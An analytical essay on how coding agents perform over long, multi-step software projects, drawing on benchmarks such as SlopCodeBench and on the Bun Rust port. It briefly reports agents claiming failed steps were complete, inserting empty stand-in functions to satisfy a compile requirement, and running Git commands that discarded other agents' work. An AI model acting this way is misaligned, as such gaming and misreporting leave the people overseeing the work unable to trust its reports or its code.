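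On isolated milestones, leading models scored over 80%. In sequence, the best result was 38.0%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands harness. The largest fall was on scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 93.2% to 21.1%. By the stricter measure of passing every test, no system completed more than 13.4% of milestones in sequence, and most of those came early. (The plain-language summary for *EvoClaw* says that agents fully completed 13% of projects, but the figure refers to milestones.)

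Precision fell the most, with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code averaging 38% precision and 56% recall. Over a project, cumulative recall grew almost linearly while precision levelled off. Deng and colleagues conclude that agents can still build new features but can't stop regressions from accumulating. This slightly overstates the agents' ability to build features. An average score above 80% requires an average recall of at least two-thirds, so at 56% the agents had become worse at building features too.

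To see how errors spread, the researchers followed each test in the Opus 4.6 runs from when it broke until the agent repaired it or the run ended. In later milestones, inherited failures and tests that could no longer run made up a growing share of the problems. Most of the problems began with ordinary logic errors, according to a second model that reviewed the code.

One regression in Dubbo shows how small such an error can be. Dubbo passes each incoming parameter along a chain of components until one accepts it. The task was to stop the last component from converting data streams. The human developer made that component accept streams but leave them unconverted. The agent made it reject streams, so no component in the chain accepted them, and three existing tests failed.

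### How much of the fall is build-up

The isolated score is over 80% partly because the researchers revised the specifications until strong models typically scored 80% to 90% on separate milestones. This doesn't invalidate the comparison with the sequential runs, which used the same specifications, but it does make the score a poor measure of how well agents do typical development work.

It could also make the sequence unfairly hard. A later test may rely on a detail of the human code that no earlier specification mentioned. The isolated agent already has that detail, but the sequential agent had no reason to create it. *ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of up to five dependent bug fixes, attributes a small portion of its failures to such hidden requirements. Deng and colleagues did replay the sequences to look for these gaps, which should have removed some of them.

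The scoring may magnify a single mistake. An unrepaired fault apparently counts against every later milestone whose tests it affects, and in a compiled language one error can stop a whole group of tests from running. A low score late in a project might therefore come from many faults or from a single serious one. That difference is important for estimating how often agents make mistakes, though it hardly matters to a team that has to release the software.

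Finally, besides having different code from the isolated agent, the sequential agent has been working in one long session, during which its harness periodically compresses its memory. Deng and colleagues found no sign that this memory management failed, but they didn't run the sequence with a fresh session for each milestone.

Even so, a fall of more than 40 points on the same tasks is strong evidence that something builds up, though it shows less clearly how much of the problem comes from faulty code.

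### Current models on longer chains

The newest models in that study were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and SWE-CI dates from the same month, March 2026. The closest evidence for current models comes from another benchmark, *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), which gave nine models 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, with two to four hours for each step. In one task, the agent upgrades a web application through successive versions of the Rails framework. About half of the tasks start from an existing codebase, and the rest start from nothing or from a bare skeleton.

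Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of its steps but completing only 18.5% of its attempts at whole tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed 36.7% of its steps and completed 6.9% of its attempts. The share of Opus 5.5's runs that had passed every step so far fell from 55% in the first fifth of a task to 19% in the last fifth.

If steps were independent, an agent that passes 56.8% of them would complete an eight-step task, the median length, about 1% of the time. Opus 5.5 did far better because its failures came in clusters. Across all nine models, agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

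Damage that spreads from one step to the next would make failures cluster, but so would other things. Some tasks are harder than others and some models are weaker, so failures would cluster even if no step affected the next. Most of the graders also retest earlier behaviour, so one unrepaired fault can fail every later step. In the tasks about making code faster, an agent can fail a step without leaving a fault behind, because correct code fails if it is no faster than the reference solution. Zeng and colleagues identify the missing control, which is to start each step from a correct solution to the earlier ones.

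Their account of how failures ended is more informative about whether agents repair their errors. Agents rarely ran out of time. In 52% of failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. An agent that believes it has succeeded won't go back to fix anything. Opus 5.5 was better than most, and reported a gap in 68% of its failed steps. Agents usually stopped when the public tests or their own tests passed. In a task on web page layout, two of the public tests covered floating elements, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. Claude Fable 5.1 passed all the public tests but sized those elements wrongly. In successful runs of the same steps, agents tended to compare the program with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original application.

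### One task from two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and collaborators, isolates the effect of inherited code more cleanly. The study used 100 sequences of three small changes from 50 Python projects. Each agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. Every task began in a fresh session, so only the starting code differed. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

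Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks when they started from their own code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When the tests of earlier tasks also had to pass, the success rate fell from 33.6% to 19.6%, a gap of 14 points. Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps, because on the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was under two points and in the other direction.

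Nearly all of the drop in performance came from failures that existed before the new task began. In 68% of cases, the agent's own code already failed some earlier test, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with every test passing. In the remaining cases, where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, agents did about as well starting from their own code (56.6%) as from the developers' (54.3%).

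In one example, a fault spread from one task to the next in a library that reads patch files. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, had to add a function that accepts a patch as text. It dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, and failed the hidden tests. The next task was to let another part of the library accept text. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it found its earlier method, reused it and failed again.

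In terms of the opening model, the repair rate in this experiment was close to zero, and faults spread only moderately. When agents inherited a failure, their solve rate on the new tasks was 7.6 percentage points lower than when they started from the developers' code. This drop is much smaller than the one in SWE-Milestone, but the changes here are also far smaller, with a median of 17 lines, and there are only three in a row.

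Pan and colleagues kept only sequences in which the developers' changes passed all the tests. The 14-point gap therefore compares the agents' code with a developer history free of known faults, which a typical human team wouldn't have. The two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are also not the strongest available, and a model that fails fewer first tasks would carry fewer failures into later ones.

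The repair rate is low largely because the agents couldn't see the tests they were failing. Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests from earlier tasks after every change, which would expose a regression while it is still easy to fix. But many of the inherited failures weren't regressions. At the second task, an inherited failure means that the agent got the first task wrong, and the test that reveals this checks behaviour that the first task introduced. On a live project that test might not exist, in which case rerunning the old tests wouldn't reveal the failure.

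## Whether code written by agents gets harder to extend

Code can pass every test and still be hard to change. Programmers use the term technical debt for shortcuts that make later changes slower or riskier. Pan and colleagues found little sign of it, since most of the difficulty of building on an agent's own code came from tests that the code already failed. But their agents made only three small changes to projects that people had designed, so they had few chances to make a bad design decision and then have to build on it.

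### Building a program in stages

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write programs from scratch and then extend them repeatedly. It contains 36 handwritten problems, each split into 3 to 8 checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and the code it wrote at the previous one. It starts in a clean environment without the earlier conversation, so it has to work out from the code why it built things as it did.

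The specifications describe only how the program behaves from the outside, such as which commands it accepts and what it prints. The agent decides how to organise the code. It sees a few examples but never the tests or their results. The problems could be solved in any programming language, though so far the researchers have tested agents only in Python.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches a folder of source code according to a list of rules:

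1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or for character patterns.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files.
3. It accepts patterns that describe the structure of code. A placeholder such as `$X` stands for any single piece of code, and if it appears twice, both places must contain the same text.
4. It can select particular kinds of code element and automatically fix what it finds.
5. It also handles Go, Rust and Java.

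An agent that scatters assumptions about Python throughout its first version has to find them at checkpoint 2 and again at checkpoint 5. If it keeps the details of each language in one place, adding a language is fairly easy. At checkpoint 3 the agent faces a different decision, because plain text search can't reliably recognise the structure of code. The agent can redesign the search to handle both kinds of rule or add a separate branch for the new kind. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues reproduce, the agent kept adding branches to a single function, which was 117 lines long by checkpoint 5.

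### Strict, isolated and core scores

The hidden tests for a checkpoint fall into four groups. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification states or shows, error tests cover failures such as invalid input, and functionality tests check the remaining behaviour exhaustively. Regression tests are all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The benchmark reports three solve rates:

- The strict rate counts checkpoints at which the program passes every test.
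- The isolated rate ignores the regression tests.
- The core rate counts only the core tests.

A single mistake can greatly lower the strict rate. Suppose an agent misses one edge case at the second of five checkpoints, never repairs it and does everything else perfectly. Its isolated score is 80%, but its strict score is 20% because only the first checkpoint counts as solved.

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested completed any problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8%. It strictly solved 29 checkpoints across 18 of the problems, an average of about 1.6 in each.

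Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, publishes newer results on its leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*. These were the best scores in November 2026:

| Solve rate | Best score | Checkpoints solved, out of 196 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16.3% | 32 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Isolated | 32.1% | 63 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Core | 74.0% | 145 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The best agents therefore usually build what the specification plainly asks for, but they miss at least one error or edge case at most checkpoints. This holds even without the regression tests, so inherited failures can't be the only reason for the low strict scores. The specification never mentions some of the missed cases, and the agent can't ask about them as a developer could.

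A strict score of 16.3% is hard to judge because no human has been scored on these tasks. The researchers checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but a good programmer who couldn't see the tests or ask questions might also miss something at most checkpoints.

### Measuring the structure of the code

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the code itself. Their measure of structural erosion shows how much of a program's complexity sits in large, complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than the number of decisions the function makes. Each function *f* then gets a "mass" that also depends on its number of source lines (SLOC):

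mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with CC above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. The small ones have a mass of 5 × √25 = 25 each, or 100 together. Erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, 200/300, or 0.67.

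Because of the cutoff, an agent could easily lower its erosion score without improving the code. If it split the large function into three pieces of similar complexity, each would fall below the cutoff and erosion would drop to zero, even if the pieces made no sense on their own.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that are flagged, duplicated or both / all lines

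A set of 137 rules flags wasteful patterns, such as a variable used only once, and another check finds duplicated lines. Verbosity is the share of a program's lines that fall in either group. If the rules flag 25 lines of a 100-line program, the other check finds 15, and 5 lines are in both groups, verbosity is 0.35.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 grew from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. Some of that growth is unavoidable because the programs did more by the end. But erosion is a share of the total, so program growth alone wouldn't raise it.

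Claude Opus 4.7's work on a resource-management tool shows how code written by agents can get harder to extend. At the first checkpoint, the tool's main function was 38 lines long and used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled seven options separately. Each option had two nearly identical branches, one for each way of typing it. The function had grown to 240 lines and its complexity from 13 to 92. The agent never wrote the small shared function that could have replaced most of the repetition.

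### How human projects compare

To find out whether this is unusual, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The agents' code was about twice as eroded and more than twice as verbose as the human code. The agent and human projects differed less in how often erosion and verbosity rose, especially verbosity, which also rose in about two-thirds of the human projects. This fits Lehman's view that programs tend to grow more complex whoever writes them.

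Orlanski and colleagues also report that, per step, erosion grew about five times as fast in the agents' programs and verbosity nearly seven times as fast. These ratios are less informative, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a commit may change a few lines of a large old one. In the earlier example, adding the function with a mass of 200 to the four small ones raises erosion from 0 to 0.67, but adding it to a project with a mass of 20,000 and an erosion of 0.34 raises erosion by less than 0.01.

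Maintainers of the human projects have had years to tidy their code, which may also explain part of the difference in average scores. There is little evidence for this in the data, since hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub averaged 0.33 for erosion, about the same as the most popular projects. But stars measure popularity rather than age or size, and even a hobby project differs from a program written in a few hours to a sequence of specifications. A fair comparison would require people to write the same programs as the agents.

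A high verbosity score isn't always a sign of neglect. Hugging Face's Transformers, a popular machine-learning library, scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average. Most of the verbosity comes from keeping a separate implementation for each family of models, which duplicates a lot of code but lets developers change one family without touching the others.

### Asking for cleaner code

The standard instructions only told agents to solve the task, so the researchers also tried two prompts that asked for better code. The "anti-slop" prompt listed habits to avoid, such as heavy nesting, needless checks and very large functions. The other told the agent to plan before coding and tidy up afterwards.

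| Model | Prompt | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 produced code that was less eroded than the average human project. The finding that agents' code is twice as eroded therefore applies to agents working without instructions to write clean code. But the prompt listed many of the patterns that the metrics count, so the agents may have improved partly by working through a checklist.

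The prompts mainly improved the agents' initial code. The code then usually got worse at about the same rate as without the prompts, although GPT-5.4's code improved over the course of a problem under the anti-slop prompt. Strict scores fell by an average of 2.4 points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the planning prompt, and the cost per checkpoint rose by about 12%. GPT-5.5 had the largest drop, from 29 solved checkpoints to 18. Teams that tell an agent to write clean code therefore have reason to check that the code still works.

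The blog post *Reading the SlopCodeBench Paper* (2026) argues that a general request for quality can't replace knowledge of a project's existing patterns, constraints and acceptance criteria. Without those, the agent has to invent "good structure from nothing". A well-run team would normally supply such guidance, so this is a fair objection to using the results to forecast how agents would perform on one. The benchmark instead measures whether agents make good structural decisions without guidance, as they would have to when working unsupervised.

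More computation can also make the code cleaner. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5's erosion is 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at extra-high effort. The cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17, but none of the three solve rates improved.

### Whether the metrics predict later trouble

If erosion makes code harder to extend, agents that start from more eroded code should do worse at the next checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues checked this in an appendix. The table shows correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

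| Measured before the next checkpoint | Correlation with its pass rate | Correlation with its cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Flagged patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicted whether the next checkpoint would succeed and only weakly predicted how much it would cost. Program length predicted both better. The correlation between erosion and pass rate stayed weak when the researchers tried other cutoffs and other measures of size.

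This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the erosion score to measure how hard code is to maintain, but it doesn't prove that bad structure is harmless. Models that write tangled code may also be better at working with it, which would hide a real effect. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had one of the highest erosion scores in the main results and the best core solve rate. The harm from bad structure may also take more than eight checkpoints to appear, or fall mainly on people who have to read the code.

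The verbosity rules have a different weakness: they can flag nearly every line, which makes them little use for telling good code from bad. In August 2026 Dex Horthy, founder of HumanLayer, which makes tools for coding agents, ran six of the problems himself. Tabbit's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a second-hand summary that could not be rechecked against his original post, reports that about 95% of GPT-5.6 Sol's lines and 86% of Claude Fable 5's broke at least one rule. Horthy thought the rules might be too aggressive.

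Snorkel AI's leaderboard has a similar problem. It lists 82.6% of GPT-6 Astra's lines as flagged but gives the model a verbosity of 0.158. By definition, verbosity can't be lower than the share of flagged lines, so at least one of these columns must not match its description. If the verbosity column is right, Astra's code is less verbose than the average human project, but that comparison is doubtful.

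Horthy's solve rates were higher than the leaderboard's. Fable 5 and Sol each strictly passed 10 of 30 checkpoints, and Kimi K3 passed 7 or 8 depending on which company hosted it. The choice of problems probably explains part of the difference, since Snorkel AI rates four of his six problems as easy but only a third of the full set. He ran each configuration once, so the tie between Fable 5 and Sol is weak evidence about which is better. Failures still accumulated in every model's work, which supports the broader finding.

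### Tidy style, lower maintainability

SWE-CI, which tested agents on existing projects, also compared the agents' code with the human developers' code. Chen and colleagues looked only at tasks the agents had solved and used two standard measures. Pylint checks conventions such as naming and line length. The maintainability index combines several measures, including cyclomatic complexity, into one score.

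Fifteen of the 20 models beat the human code on Pylint more often than they lost to it, but all 20 did worse on the maintainability index. Chen and colleagues conclude that models learn explicit, local conventions more easily than good overall structure. The maintainability result is unlikely to be due to chance, since it held for all 20 models, but a count of wins and losses doesn't measure the size of the difference. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether a lower index made the code harder to change.

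The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers had. Chen and colleagues interpret the developers' extra lines as an investment in better structure, but at least part of the difference has a simpler explanation. The instructions told the agents to make only necessary changes and not to widen the scope of the work, which would lead them to write less code and restructure less, however well they could design software. The developers' changes covered months of ordinary development, including work that the tests may not have checked.

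### Building on agents' code and on people's

Paired comparisons, like the one Pan and colleagues ran, test maintainability more directly. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran one on 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*. They deleted the bodies of certain functions and had an agent rewrite them until the project's existing tests passed. The agent then attempted the original benchmark task twice, once starting from the human version of those functions and once from its own.

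One study tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer tasks when it built on its own code. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for refactoring.

Patel and colleagues examined 405 cases in which the agent succeeded when starting from one version of the code, either the human version or an agent's rewrite, and failed when starting from the other. Neither the complexity nor the length of the rewritten functions predicted which version would lead to success. Changes to how the code checked its input or handled errors were a better predictor, nearly doubling the odds that the agent would succeed from the human version and fail from the rewrite. For example, a rewritten function might return an empty value where the human version raised an error.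 An AI judge traced about a fifth of the failures it examined to such changes, which leaves most of them unexplained.

The experiment may be slightly unfair to the agents. Patel and colleagues removed cases in which the agent's rewrite already solved the follow-on task. The comparison required this, but it meant that an agent got no credit for avoiding a bug that the human version contained.

Pan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about agents' code that passed all earlier tests. After excluding tasks that the agent had already solved by accident, they could rule out a disadvantage of more than half a percentage point. They also examined whether properties of the agents' changes, including size, complexity and the number of other parts of the program affected, predicted failure on the next task. None did, but the analysis covered only 36 failures.

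The two studies' results may differ because Patel and colleagues had agents rewrite the functions that the next task needed, while many of Pan and colleagues' tasks were more loosely connected. The studies also used different models. Together, the results suggest that inheriting working code from an agent lowers the next agent's performance by between zero and several percentage points.

Code that passes its tests can still fail when later changes build on it, as an example from Pan and colleagues shows. An agent had to make a Python 2 library for scheduled jobs run on Python 3, which no longer has some of the names the library used. The developer had defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only in the function that the task exercised. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later changes from the project's history then added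 code that used the missing names, and 8 of 10 tests failed with the agent's version. The developer's fix was more robust, but the comparison is a little harsh, because anyone adding that code to the agent's version would have seen the error as soon as they ran it.

All these experiments measure how well agents extend code, which may not match how well people extend it. A randomised trial has tested people, but with an earlier kind of AI tool that suggests code as developers type. In the trial's plan, *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), developers first add to a program, some with AI assistants and some without. New developers then extend the results without AI, and the researchers compare measures such as completion time and code quality.

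*Echoes of AI* (2025) found no reliable evidence that AI-assisted code was faster or slower for people to extend. Whether the original developer was proficient in Java mattered more than whether they had used AI. That is mildly reassuring about the assistants of the time, but a person chose what to accept from them, whereas today's agents can write whole programs without anyone reading the code. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend the agents' code in their own experiment, but that would have required too many developers.

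## What large programs built mostly by agents show

During 2026, engineers published accounts of agents producing 100,000 lines of code or more in days or weeks, far more than in any of the controlled experiments. The best documented is the rewrite of Bun, Cherny's favourite example. In the most successful cases, the agents could automatically check new code against an existing program or test suite. These projects are strong evidence of what agents can do with such a reference, but much weaker evidence of what they can do without one.

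### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun runs programs written in JavaScript and TypeScript, installs their packages and runs their tests. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. His team kept fixing the same kinds of bugs, such as using memory after releasing it or releasing it twice. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought rewriting it in Rust would take three engineers who knew the code about a year.

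Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents did it in 11 days in May. (Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner works there, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.) He wanted a mechanical translation that kept the architecture, so that anyone who understood the Zig code would also understand the Rust. The work went in stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the result up as a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a table for later agents.
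2. Agents translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448.
3. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They got basic commands to run, then worked through the failing tests until none were left.

At the peak, about 64 instances of Claude were working at once. For each piece of work, one instance wrote the code, two looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer caught a memory bug in code that had compiled cleanly. The code called a library to close a communication channel. The library finishes closing a channel slightly later, but Rust would have freed the channel's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

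Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both versions. On Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. Two days after the first run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were running. The model usage would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

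One engineer supervised all this, but he had written the original program, and he spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output. When something went wrong, he changed their instructions and let them fix the code. Early on, agents sharing a copy of the project ran Git commands that set aside or discarded each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later he asked for everything to compile, and agents put empty stand-ins in place of functions that wouldn't. Some also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and both habits stopped within hours. The tests would probably have exposed the empty functions eventually, but much later, when they would have taken more work to fix.

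### What got past the tests

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 regressions from the port, about one for every 28,000 lines of the original, and had fixed them all.

Most of the errors came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a single line of Zig both updated the development server's list of files and checked the result. The agents translated it into a kind of Rust check that the compiler leaves out of released versions, so the list stopped updating for users but still updated in the developers' debug builds. A reviewer comparing the two versions would have seen nearly identical text.

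Another regression is more typical of long projects. While translating the code that stores file names, an agent used a placeholder for the size of a block of memory and left a comment that a later phase would supply the real value, but none did. The number of names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. The whole test suite had passed with the placeholder in place.

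The new version also brought large gains. Building the same project 2,000 times in one process used 6,745 MB of memory in the old version and 609 MB in the new one. By July, the new version had fixed 128 bugs that Sumner's team could reproduce in the old one. Prisma, which makes database software, had found that when a paused server resumed, Bun's pool of database connections still counted dead connections as live, so new queries waited forever. When Prisma tested the new version, the failures it had seen on the old one were gone. But not all of these gains came from the translation, because the team also made separate repairs after the merge.

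Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since 17 June. Willison confirmed this independently by searching the shipped program and finding the names of 563 Rust source files. According to Sumner, Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux and otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Claude Code has many users, so this is good evidence that the port was sound, at least for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses.

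### The months after the merge

Passing the tests took 11 days, but the first stable release, Bun 1.4, came 14 weeks after the merge, on 20 August. Sumner had originally announced it for 7 July, and Piirainen lists the missed dates in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. The port can explain only part of the delay, because the release also included other work. According to Sumner and colleagues' *Bun 1.4* (2026), it fixed over 2,900 issues, added features such as browser automation, and passed 1,517 more of the tests written for Node.js, the older program that Bun is meant to replace.

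More regressions appeared once everyone could install it. The notes for the next release, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), dated 4 September, list 202 fixed issues and label 15 entries as regressions in 1.4.0. Some were serious:

- Network requests with a time limit of four seconds or less could give up early.
- A download could lose its last part if the server closed the connection during an upload.
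- The build tool could drop code that a program needed, which then crashed.

The notes don't show whether the port, a new feature or an updated component caused each of them. If the port caused all 15, the known total would be 34, or about one for every 16,000 lines of Zig. That rate still seems low for a change of this size, though users have probably not found every fault. Judging the rate properly would require a similar count for earlier releases, when people wrote most of the code.

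*Bun v1.4.2* (Dylan, 2026) fixed two further regressions one day later. One affected AsyncLocalStorage, which lets a program keep data about each request it is handling. Version 1.4.1 had made it about twice as fast, and that change probably broke it. If so, the fault came from ordinary maintenance after the port.

Agents now appear to do most of that maintenance. Piirainen found that in one month, shortly before version 1.4 came out, Bun's automated contributor made about 15,800 commits and Sumner made 790. He quotes Sumner as saying that most pull requests now come from "Claude prompting Claude". More than 5,000 pull requests were open at the time. Many may be duplicates or abandoned experiments, but the queue could also be that long because agents propose changes faster than anyone can review them.

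Bun has therefore become a large test of how well agents maintain software. By December, less than seven months had passed since the merge and less than four since the stable release.

### A compiler checked against GCC

The Bun agents could read the old code as well as test against it, but agents in an experiment published in February 2026 had only reference behaviour to test against. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes asking 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor) without internet access. After two weeks and just under $20,000, they had written 100,000 lines of Rust that could compile the Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

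Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the agents without a manager. Each one claimed a task by writing a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged it with the others' changes and released the claim. A new session with no memory of the last one then chose another task. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because an agent working alone will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it's the wrong one.

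The arrangement stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is one huge task, so all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the test program switched some of the remaining files to GCC and tried again, which narrowed down which files the agents' compiler was getting wrong. Each agent could then work on a different bug.

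The compiler wasn't yet a drop-in replacement for an established one. The programs it produced with every optimisation switched on were less efficient than those GCC produced with none. Linux also needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up on some processors. The agents' compiler produced a version of more than 60 KB, over the 32 KB limit, so it calls GCC for that part. Carlini rated the compiler's own source code as reasonable but far below an expert's.

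Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits and mostly failed, because new features and bug fixes "frequently broke existing functionality". He had already added automatic checks to stop new commits from breaking old code. Opus 4.6 showed the same weakness on SWE-Milestone, but Carlini's project had unusually good tests. Those tests could reveal a break and block the commit, but they couldn't make the code easy enough to change for the next attempt to succeed.

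Results also depend on the model. Carlini reports that earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 could pass large test suites but not compile any large real project. Sumner began the Bun port three months after Carlini published, with a stronger model, so it would be a mistake to treat the compiler's limits as limits on today's agents.

Willison called the compiler Anthropic's version of FastRender, a web browser that agents built for the programming-tool company Cursor. A browser, like the compiler, gives agents plenty to check their work against, since the web has published standards, public tests and several working browsers. Such projects make good demonstrations partly because anyone can see whether the result works, which also makes them easier for agents than most new software of the same size.

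### What reference behaviour does for an agent

A port's requirements already exist in a form that a computer can check. In the Astropy case, models added support for reading a new file format but not for writing it. If they had been porting an older program that did both, the code for writing would have been visible in the old program, and any test of writing would have failed on the new one.

Reference behaviour also makes errors much easier to repair. In the earlier model of a sequence of changes, a codebase stayed mostly sound if each later change had a good chance of repairing an existing fault. Pan and colleagues measured a repair rate close to zero, largely because their agents couldn't see the tests they were failing. Sumner's agents could see every failure, and he kept them working until none were left. The ported code had 972 failing test files, which is terrible by the standards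 of SWE-Milestone, but it took only days to repair.

The agents also didn't have to supply a good design. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argues in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that Bun's Zig code was already poor, and he writes that his team had grown "increasingly horrified" as it read the code over the years. He is hardly neutral, since Zig has lost one of its best-known users and his relations with Sumner had soured well before that. But both men's accounts imply that the Rust version inherits whatever was good or bad about the old structure, as Sumner says the new codebase feels very similar to the old one. The port therefore can't show whether agents would have designed Bun well.

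The same limit applies to MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI in which a model rebuilds an existing program. It can measure how large a program an agent can reproduce. But the program being copied doesn't change, so even a perfect score wouldn't show how well the agent's version could be adapted to later requirements.

### How much of this carries over to maintenance

Ports may be better evidence about long projects than critics expect, because a lot of maintenance also involves matching existing behaviour. Examples include restructuring code, moving to a new platform and upgrading a library. When a team adds a feature, the rest of the program should usually behave as it did before, and the existing tests check some of that behaviour. In the survey of 487 organisations, more than half of maintenance effort went on work other than enhancements for customers, and much of that work changes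 little that users are meant to notice.

The port was also a long project. The agents made thousands of commits, and later stages depended on decisions from earlier ones. For example, Sumner wanted to split the program into about 100 separately compiled parts, which ruled out circular dependencies between them. His first attempt at this was inadequate. Agents had to decide where to put the code that created these dependencies and then restructure it while staying close to the original design. The project should have failed if agents' errors inevitably build up faster than agents can repair them.

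Bun still benefits from having outside references to test against. Its developers can compare new features with Node.js, and the 10 October release, Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026), adds a type checker that passes all of the official conformance tests. The type checker is another port, this time of Microsoft's. Software that implements a standard or imitates another product can often be developed this way, and a lot of important infrastructure is.

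Most business software can't be checked against an older program, so an agent can't use one to test whether a new invoicing rule is what the finance department wanted. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the agents' C compiler and was generally impressed. According to Willison's summary (2026), Lattner predicts that AI will take over rewrites and translation, while design and stewardship become more important. This division of labour fits the evidence from Bun well, though people may not keep the design work forever.

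Some agent-built products have no original to copy. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes one that the company's Codex agents built. The agents could query the application's logs and performance measurements, restart it, repeat a workload and try out the interface as a user would, and a single run often lasted more than six hours. These checks work well for finding crashes and slow responses. They can also show whether a user can complete a task, but someone first has to decide which tasks matter and what should happen in each. The team first tried to give agents this kind of guidance in one large instruction file. When that failed, it switched to a short guide that pointed to other documents.

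Published successes also leave out the attempts that failed. Ronacher wrote about his failed attempt at a Python variant, but most people would delete a result like that. Readers therefore can't tell from a few success stories how often projects of this size succeed, even if every number in those stories is correct.

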